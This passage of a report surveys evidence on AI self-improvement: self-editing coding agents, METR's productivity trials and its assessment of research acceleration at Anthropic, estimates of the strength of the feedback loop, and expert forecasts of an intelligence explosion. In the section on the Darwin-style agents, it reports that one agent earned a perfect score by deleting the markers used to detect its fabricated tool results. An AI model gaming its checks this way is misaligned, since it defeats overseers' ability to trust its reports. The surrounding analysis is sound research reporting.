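5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Only the code around the language model changes. The model itself stays fixed, as does the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The first agent could do little more than run commands and replace whole files. Later agents could view a file line by line, replace a single passage, try a task several times, and ask another model to choose the best attempt.

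The first agent solved 20 per cent of the test problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and after 80 rounds the best agent solved 50 per cent. The researchers also ran the agents with other models and on other tests.

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same model as in the search | 20.0 per cent | 50.0 per cent |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 per cent | 59.5 per cent |
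| SWE-bench, with OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0 per cent | 33.0 per cent |
| Polyglot, a test in several programming languages | 14.2 per cent | 30.7 per cent |
| Polyglot, agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2 per cent | 28.9 per cent |
| SWE-bench, agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0 per cent | 24.5 per cent |

The improvements carry over to other models and tests, so they don't just reflect the quirks of one model or test. But some of the apparent gain was luck, because the top scorer among many agents on a short test has usually benefited from chance as well as ability. The best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search and only 30.7 per cent on the full set.

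To test whether self-improvement itself helped, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the first agent made every change, even after better agents had appeared. Its gains tapered off quickly, while the full system continued to improve. A version that had no archive and always built on the latest agent also did worse, because one bad change made all later ones harder. The first comparison is the most direct evidence in these experiments that gains can lead to further gains.

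But the experiment doesn't show acceleration. The benchmark score is a poor measure of acceleration because it can't exceed 100 per cent, and the researchers assume, without testing it separately, that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. One run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, and they don't know whether a longer run would keep producing gains. They expect the fixed model to limit the system eventually. Better tools let an agent use more of its model's abilities, but at some point little unused ability remains. The best agent also did no better than the best open agents that people had built by hand, and worse than the leading commercial ones.

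The same team saw an agent exploit its scoring system, as EURISKO had. In a side experiment, they rewarded agents for no longer making up the results of tools they hadn't run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect made-up results.

Later systems relax some of these restrictions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), chooses parents by how well their descendants do. This makes sense because the highest-scoring agent isn't always the best one to build on. In Zhang and colleagues' run, the line that led to the best agent twice passed through an agent that scored lower than its parent. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit the procedure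 they use to modify themselves, and their gains extend to several kinds of task.

The main limit of these approaches is that they all mainly change the software around a model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions could rewrite their own training code and produce a new model, which would remove that limit. Doing so would also make each round far slower and more expensive, because the system would have to train a model before it could tell whether a change had helped.

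### METR's trials with programmers

Most AI research still involves people, so its speed also depends on how much AI helps them. In an early experiment in the first half of 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took about 20 per cent longer when AI was allowed, though the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

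The tools in that trial are long out of date. METR (2026) began to repeat it on a larger scale in August 2025, but more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the results probably understate the gain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), by the blogger TFD, calculates a speed-up of 6 per cent from the data, rising to 12 per cent for tasks on which developers had expected AI to help a lot. METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

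The first trial therefore doesn't show what effect current tools have. It is still a good reason to be cautious about programmers' own estimates, which were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

### AI research with a fixed goal

AI systems do best at research when a computer can score the result. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark, says that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

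Because the task stayed the same, this is good evidence that newer models are much better at this kind of work. Anthropic points out that it doesn't mean the company can train its real models 52 times as fast. Code that can be made 52 times faster must have started at less than 2 per cent of the achievable speed. Training code at a leading company is far more efficient than that, so it has much less room to improve. The human figure is only the time a person takes to reach a fourfold gain, so it doesn't show how much a person could achieve in a month.

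Another Anthropic experiment left more of the choices to the AI. The problem was whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A team can measure success on a scale from 0 per cent, where the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, to 100 per cent, where it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. For example, if the supervisor scores 60 on a test and the strong model could score 80 with correct answers to train on, a score of 65 closes 25 per cent of the gap.

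Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings, closed 97 per cent. They worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. This is an impressive result on an unsolved problem, but the conditions suited the agents. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, so the agents could always tell whether they were making progress. The method they found also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

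### AI research without a fixed goal

Much research is harder to judge because it has no score to improve. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences for peer review. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its system to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But peer review is inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two separate committees judge the same submissions, and the results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

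Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an AI agent the central question of a finished but unpublished paper and asked one of the original researchers to grade the agent's paper like a conference submission. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the grader had already spent months on the question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that predicts from tables receives data unlike its training data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running itself and its helpers, a separate budget for experiments, and web access.

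The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Twelve collaborators had predicted the outcome, and their median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that a paper would get at least a weak acceptance. The agents repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of hours of chip time with almost no help, although nearly all the collaborators had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

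The agents failed at deciding what to do next. In the project on personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the project on tables, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small experiments on artificial data, and then spent the remaining days arguing that no good method existed. Both agents regularly sent drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although each finished with more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

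The AI reviewer noticed many of the flaws that the human graders later described. If an AI can reliably recognise bad research, developers could use its verdicts to train agents to do better research, and the weakness might not last long. But this reviewer reviewed only bad papers, so nobody knows whether it can recognise a good one.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the software around the model had caused the earlier result. That agent used more realistic data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced a weak negative result.

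Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Six days is much less time than the original researchers had, although neither of the first two agents used up its budget. The core team says it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and it published its reviews and most of its records so that others can check its interpretation. A bigger limitation is that the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had restricted its ability to do advanced AI research, and newer models have appeared since.

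Current agents may be very good at improving a score and much worse at deciding what is worth trying, which would explain both the successes and the failures. What this means for an intelligence explosion depends on whether AI progress comes mostly from many small improvements or from a few large ideas. Anthropic's essay argues that large new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress consists of scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. The NanoGPT speedrun supports this, since many small changes added up to a large gain and AI agents have since beaten its human baseline. But Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the progress they could explain to two ideas. If future progress follows that pattern, agents like those in Kirgis and colleagues' study could quickly use up the small improvements and then have to wait for someone to find the next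 large one.

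## What has been observed inside AI companies

If AI is speeding up research at AI companies, their models should be improving faster than they used to. The whole self-improvement loop runs inside these companies, so for a long time outsiders could judge this only from released models and what the companies chose to publish. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR study its internal records. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

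### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The team had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, past measurements of algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, internal surveys, the amount of computing power used for each kind of training, and Anthropic's spending on running AI agents.

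The unreleased models mattered because staff were already using them for research. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR studied scores and records but did not ask to test the models itself.

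METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies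 how to develop AI faster. METR's conclusions are therefore the independent judgement of people who saw the data, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company preparing to go public might want investors to see rapid progress and regulators to see little danger, so its figures need an outside check more than usual.

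### How METR measured the pace

The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The true uncertainty is wider than the interval, which according to Brinsa covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

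This assumption matters because Anthropic's best models now pass most of the tasks. Indexes of this kind commonly use an S-shaped curve to convert scores into ability, and on that curve going from 90 to 95 per cent adds almost twice as much to measured ability as going from 50 to 60. The measured progress of the strongest models then depends heavily on a few hard tasks and on how hard they really are.

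When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR therefore based its estimate on the redacted evidence as well as the index. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. A year of work would produce what used to take about 16 months if the multiple were 1.3, or three years if it were 3.

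The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and an answer somebody can check. AI learns such tasks most easily, so an index made of them may rise faster than AI's ability to do open-ended research. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed at research of that kind. Anthropic likewise reported, in its June essay on AI that builds itself, that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was still much worse at choosing goals.

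METR adds that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Part of the later speed-up would then be a return to normal, and METR's figure would be too high. But METR also notes that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects outside the laboratory, so the figure could instead be too low.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration in progress. It reached this figure partly by looking for other causes. Another input could explain the acceleration only if it had started to grow faster, and METR is confident that growth in computing power for training has not sped up.

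Hiring is harder to rule out. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI's help they now try far more. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards. Anthropic's staff disagree about the share. The 80 per cent is a subjective estimate, and some of the evidence behind it is secret.

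Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. Without the additional help from AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast, so AI raises the pace from 1.2 to 2, or by about two-thirds. A company could test this directly by having some research teams work without AI for several months, but that would be expensive for a company competing with others.

Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. The voters put little effort into their answers, and a person who prepares an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result.

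People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers said AI made them three times as fast, but the median increase they reported in the value of their work was only 1.4-fold to twofold, depending on the question. METR saw reasons to doubt even these answers.

AI still mostly assists human researchers. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Recursive self-improvement at Anthropic is therefore still weak in that people run the process, even if AI already contributes substantially to improving AI.

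### What the companies count

The companies' own figures mostly measure how much of the work AI does. Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May. This share is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up the work, because it could reach 100 per cent without saving any time if engineers spent as long checking Claude's code as they would have spent writing their own.

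Anthropic later introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September it reported that the share had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Leading a project is closer to what a self-improving AI would have to do than writing code is. But Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and a project that Claude leads may still produce a bad result.

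OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

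These three measures can't be ranked because each company chose its own definition and did its own measuring. They all suggest that AI does more of the research than it did a year ago, but they don't show how much this has changed the pace of progress, which is what METR tried to estimate.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the real gain in a note, but some of his colleagues reject its assumptions.

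Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps only with that half. In the simplest economic model, research output is then the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of the amount of other work. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises about 2.8-fold, the square root of eight. Doubling research output would take four times as much code.

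Kwa found that, given the eightfold rise in code output, the result depends surprisingly little on how well extra code can replace other work, such as interpreting experiments.

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed-up in writing code | Share of time now spent on code | Rise in research per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17 per cent | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50 per cent | 2.83-fold |
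| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83 per cent | 2.91-fold |

In the first row, code is a poor substitute for other work, so researchers would have little use for eight times as much of it unless writing it had become extremely fast, and they would spend the time saved on other things. In the last row, code is a good substitute, so researchers spend most of their day producing it, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The differences in speed-up and in time spent coding nearly cancel out.

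The calculation assumes that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code, but AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial with open-source developers, the central estimate was that they wrote 1.83 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If this also applies to Anthropic, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold. Kwa's more detailed model, in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, then gives a 1.84-fold to 2.08-fold rise in research.

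Researchers may also write code they would never have bothered with before. Kwa mentions a colleague's web page for watching AI agents, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics to check one result. Some people may write more code because it has become fun. Kwa still thinks coding agents alone have probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, and his central estimate is about 2.5 times.

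The company's overall progress rises by less than the gain from labour, because research also needs computing power. Kwa estimates the overall gain by raising the gain from labour to the power of 0.55, a rule that Ryan Greenblatt proposed. The table shows the results for several figures.

| Estimate of productivity per researcher | Resulting speed-up in research overall |
|---|---|
| 1.84-fold to 2.08-fold, allowing for longer code | 1.4-fold to 1.5-fold |
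| 2.5-fold, Kwa's central estimate | 1.7-fold |
| 2.83-fold, simplest model | 1.8-fold |
| 12-fold, Slack polls | 3.9-fold |

Kwa's central estimate gives almost the same increase as METR's later guess of two-thirds for AI's contribution. The agreement is mildly reassuring because one estimate starts from lines of code and the other from test scores, but they cover different months and both depend on judgement. Taken literally, the Slack polls imply a faster pace than the top of METR's range. Either the staff were too optimistic or computing power holds back research more than Greenblatt's rule allows.

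### Anthropic's warning threshold

In its safety policy, Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if AI doubles the company's pace of progress and the faster pace lasts. Within a few months, Anthropic came closer to describing its own progress in those terms.

| Document | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview system card, April 2026 | "Well short of" a lasting doubling because of AI |
| Public risk report, August 2026 | Significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
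| Private version of the same report | Just below 2, and plausibly above it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times as fast |

Some of these figures count only the effect of AI, while others compare how fast benchmark scores grew before and after a certain date. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released.

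In May, before its visit, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected that the report relied on a small and imprecise staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it can do all the work itself.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly 2" would have informed readers better than "less than 2".

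Whether Anthropic has now crossed the threshold depends on the baseline. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI's contribution is slightly less than a doubling. But researchers already used some AI between March 2024 and October 2025, so the gain would be larger compared with a company that used none. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including its position on the threshold.

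### Whether spending on computing explains the gains

AI companies buy far more chips every year, and sceptics argue that this accounts for much of the progress. Ramez Naam, whose earlier calculation Gwern criticised, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that research keeps getting harder, so companies need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI, just to maintain their pace. He expects AI to improve very quickly compared with other technologies, but without an explosion.

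METR's comparison answers part of this objection. Anthropic was also using more computing power every year before October 2025, so steady growth in computing power explains the earlier pace but not the increase. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if Anthropic had to stop buying chips. Kwa estimates that computing power triples every year and that this alone raises the total input to research about 1.6-fold. Without that growth, progress might slow even if AI kept helping as much as it does now.

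A more specific version of the objection concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about METR's tests of how long a task AI can complete, argues that developers have recently made faster gains by using a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. A company that raises the share from 1 to 50 per cent gives this training fifty times as much computing power, even if the total stays the same, but it can't repeat that increase. By this argument, progress would speed up for a few years and then return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

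METR saw figures for each kind of training and may well have considered this explanation. But it didn't publish separate estimates for each stage, so outsiders can't rule the explanation out. They also can't tell how much of AI's contribution depends on Anthropic spending ever more on running its agents. METR excluded faster growth in training as the cause of the acceleration, but agents that write code or analyse experiments also run on chips. If the number of agents can't keep rising, their contribution to research may level off.

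METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, whether in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Its reasons for the finding are mostly redacted. The finding is some evidence that progress is not about to stall, but it is little evidence about how AI self-improvement would proceed with a fixed stock of chips.

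### A faster rate or a rising one

METR's figure of 1.9 compares the average pace in two periods. It could reflect either a one-time increase, like a car that goes from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour and stays there, or a self-sustaining acceleration, in which the pace keeps rising.

Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If Anthropic's earlier pace was similar, its models now gain about 27 points a year. At a steady rate, they would gain 27 points in each of the next two years. If the pace doubled again each year, they would gain 54 points and then 108. The difference is hard to see in the first year because only a few models are released in that time.

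A third possibility was a single jump, since one unusually good model can raise the average rate of improvement for a year even if later models improve at the old pace. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could support this interpretation, because they show a jump at Claude Mythos and little change otherwise. The unreleased models make it less likely, because they continued to improve quickly after the jump.

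Some evidence suggests the pace is still rising. METR's estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when it included the newest models, and METR says some of the growth rates it saw had recently increased further. Staff also reported that the gain from the latest model was twice as large as the gain from Mythos 5. But 1.7 lies well within METR's confidence interval, the growth rates are secret, and the staff reports are unreliable.

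A better test would compare how well different curves fit the scores. Epoch AI has done this with public data, using eight curves that range from a steady rate of progress to much faster growth. It also chose the models in four ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can seem to progress faster than it does. An analysis of Anthropic's internal models would need the same care, since the company finished three of them in about four months.

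The published data therefore fit a lasting increase in the pace at Anthropic better than a pace that keeps rising. This is less reassuring than it sounds because AI's share of the increase is growing. If other causes produced much of the increase in late 2025 and AI now accounts for most of it, AI's contribution has been rising even if the total has stayed about the same.

### What METR's finding implies about the strength of the loop

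Cunningham and colleagues calculated a strength of about 0.56 for the self-improvement loop, which would need a strength above 1 to sustain itself. Naam thinks the loop would have to become five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a current strength of only 0.1 to 0.2.

These estimates imply different increases in the pace of progress. When the strength *s* is below 1, the loop is too weak to sustain itself, and each gain is smaller than the last. The pace still rises permanently, eventually by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), so a strength of 0.5 would double it.

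| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 (Naam) | 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast |
| 0.56 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 2.3 times as fast |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

METR's central estimates imply that AI has raised the pace by about two-thirds, which corresponds to a strength of 0.4. That is at least twice Naam's figure. If the total speed-up is only 1.3, at the low end of METR's range, the strength is about 0.18 and Naam could still be right. He published his argument in September, before METR's assessment, and acknowledged that he might be wrong and that the debate needed better data.

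The figure of 0.4 may be too low, because AI can improve software but did not make Anthropic's computing power for training grow faster. Suppose half of the earlier progress came from larger training runs and half from better software. For total progress to double while the contribution from larger runs stays the same, software progress has to triple. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of that increase, the strength is about 0.53, close to Cunningham and colleagues' estimate.

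All of this assumes that the pace has settled. A loop with a strength of 1.2 would also pass through a twofold speed-up before reaching much higher ones, and METR's data can't rule this out. The finding makes a very weak loop less plausible, but it doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining.

The staff reports allow a rougher check. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at a 15 per cent gain in research productivity per point on the capability index, which would double productivity in about five points. They estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent, which would double it in about eight. Anthropic's staff said that their productivity had doubled since Mythos 5. If that took four months, and the models gained 27 points a year, productivity doubled over about nine points, or 8 per cent a point. That is below the 15 per cent threshold, but emoji votes are weak evidence. If algorithms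 improve as quickly as Ho guesses, the threshold would also fall to 7 per cent, and the gain would be slightly above it.

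## What experts and forecasters expect

METR's data are consistent with both a lasting twofold speed-up and the early stage of an explosion, so forecasts for the next few years have to rely partly on judgement. Many surveys cover when AI will reach human level, but few cover what would happen next. In those few, estimates of the chance of an explosion range from 8 per cent to about 50 per cent, partly because the surveys define an explosion differently.

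### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked researchers the same question in several surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey from autumn 2023. The 2,778 respondents (a response rate of 15 per cent) had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences or journals. A random subset of 299 answered the question about an explosion.

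In this question, respondents say how likely they think it is that the following argument is "broadly correct". If AI systems do "nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. This feedback loop could then make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

The table gives the median answers to this and two related questions. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

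| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60 per cent | 41–60 per cent | 41–60 per cent |
| Explosive technological progress 2 years after high-level machine intelligence | 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| The same, 30 years after | 80 per cent | 80 per cent | 80 per cent |
| AI vastly better than people 2 years after | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
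| The same, 30 years after | 50 per cent | 60 per cent | 60 per cent |

Opinions varied widely around the medians. In the 2016 round, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers, 29 per cent of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely or quite likely to be correct, 21 per cent gave it about even odds, and 50 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median was therefore on the border between "about even" and "unlikely".

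These answers barely changed, while other forecasts changed a lot. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and the year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. Recent progress seems to have changed their minds about when such machines will arrive, but not about what would follow. Either their views on the feedback loop don't depend on recent progress, or few of them had thought much about the loop.

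Answers to the main question are hard to convert into a probability that AI itself will improve explosively. The question is whether the loop "could" cause a tenfold speed-up, so a researcher who gives that only a one-in-five chance can still agree. But the question also covers all technology, so a researcher who expects AI software to improve rapidly while drug trials and factories stay slow should reject the argument.

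Wording had a large effect elsewhere in the survey. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines doing every occupation instead of every task, the median date moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two milestones are very similar. A difference this large suggests that the median answers about an intelligence explosion are only a rough guide to what researchers believe.

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade with only half as much of any one input. Researchers thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that less research effort or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. If they are right, a huge automated workforce would multiply research effort, which is one of the less important inputs. However, so many people answered 0 or 100 per cent that Grace and colleagues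 suspect some misunderstood the question.

### METR's forecasting pilot

METR (2025) asked about a more precisely defined speed-up in a small pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and ten "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions.

The study measures progress in effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a new model is trained with twice as much computing as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much computing for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would make progress at least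 three times as fast. For example, if effective compute grew tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow an average of at least a thousandfold a year for two years.

The experts' median probability was 20 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. When the participants assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5 per cent. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would become that capable, although medians from such small groups can easily shift by chance. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

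The two groups disagreed far more about the effects on society. METR asked about extreme events such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 per cent for every event, and the experts' was above 18 per cent. The gap remained even when the forecasts assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, because the superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

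METR calls the results only suggestive and says its experts don't represent AI specialists in general. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled doesn't settle the forecast, because it uses benchmark scores and a different baseline. The last two-year period that counts toward the forecast begins in January 2027.

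### Interviews with researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, just before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews.

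Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research. Academics more often expected major obstacles, though one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Some company researchers said they had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. Others explained the divide by saying that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to join these companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. Academics said their culture rewards criticism and that talking about an intelligence explosion can damage a researcher's reputation.

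Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Two others thought generating ideas would be easy but recognising the good ones would be hard. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' later study had much the same weakness.

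The proportions in this study can't be generalised to the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations or contacts from an AI safety research programme. The definition participants heard was also ambiguous, because it described AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time", with "exponential growth" as the result. In the growth models these are different outcomes, since exponential growth needs only an *r* of 1.

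CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found a similar split at an expert workshop it held in July 2025. Some observers took the growing use of AI inside AI companies as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw AI as just another software tool.

### A joint paper by academics and company researchers

In September 2026, 22 researchers published a joint assessment of the evidence, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The researchers define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, and conclude that preliminary evidence suggests one is possible through software alone.

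Their case starts from the size of the research workforce. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. They calculate that if AI matched top human researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one company's existing chips could do the work of at least several million such researchers. They also mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

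Chan and colleagues think diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, but they acknowledge that this rests on limited data and simplified models. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and the evidence on tasks that resist automation indirect. They have no direct evidence on how much slow steps, such as training runs of three months or more, would hold back progress. They think AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to start an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

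Their most dramatic figure comes from Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half of full automation.

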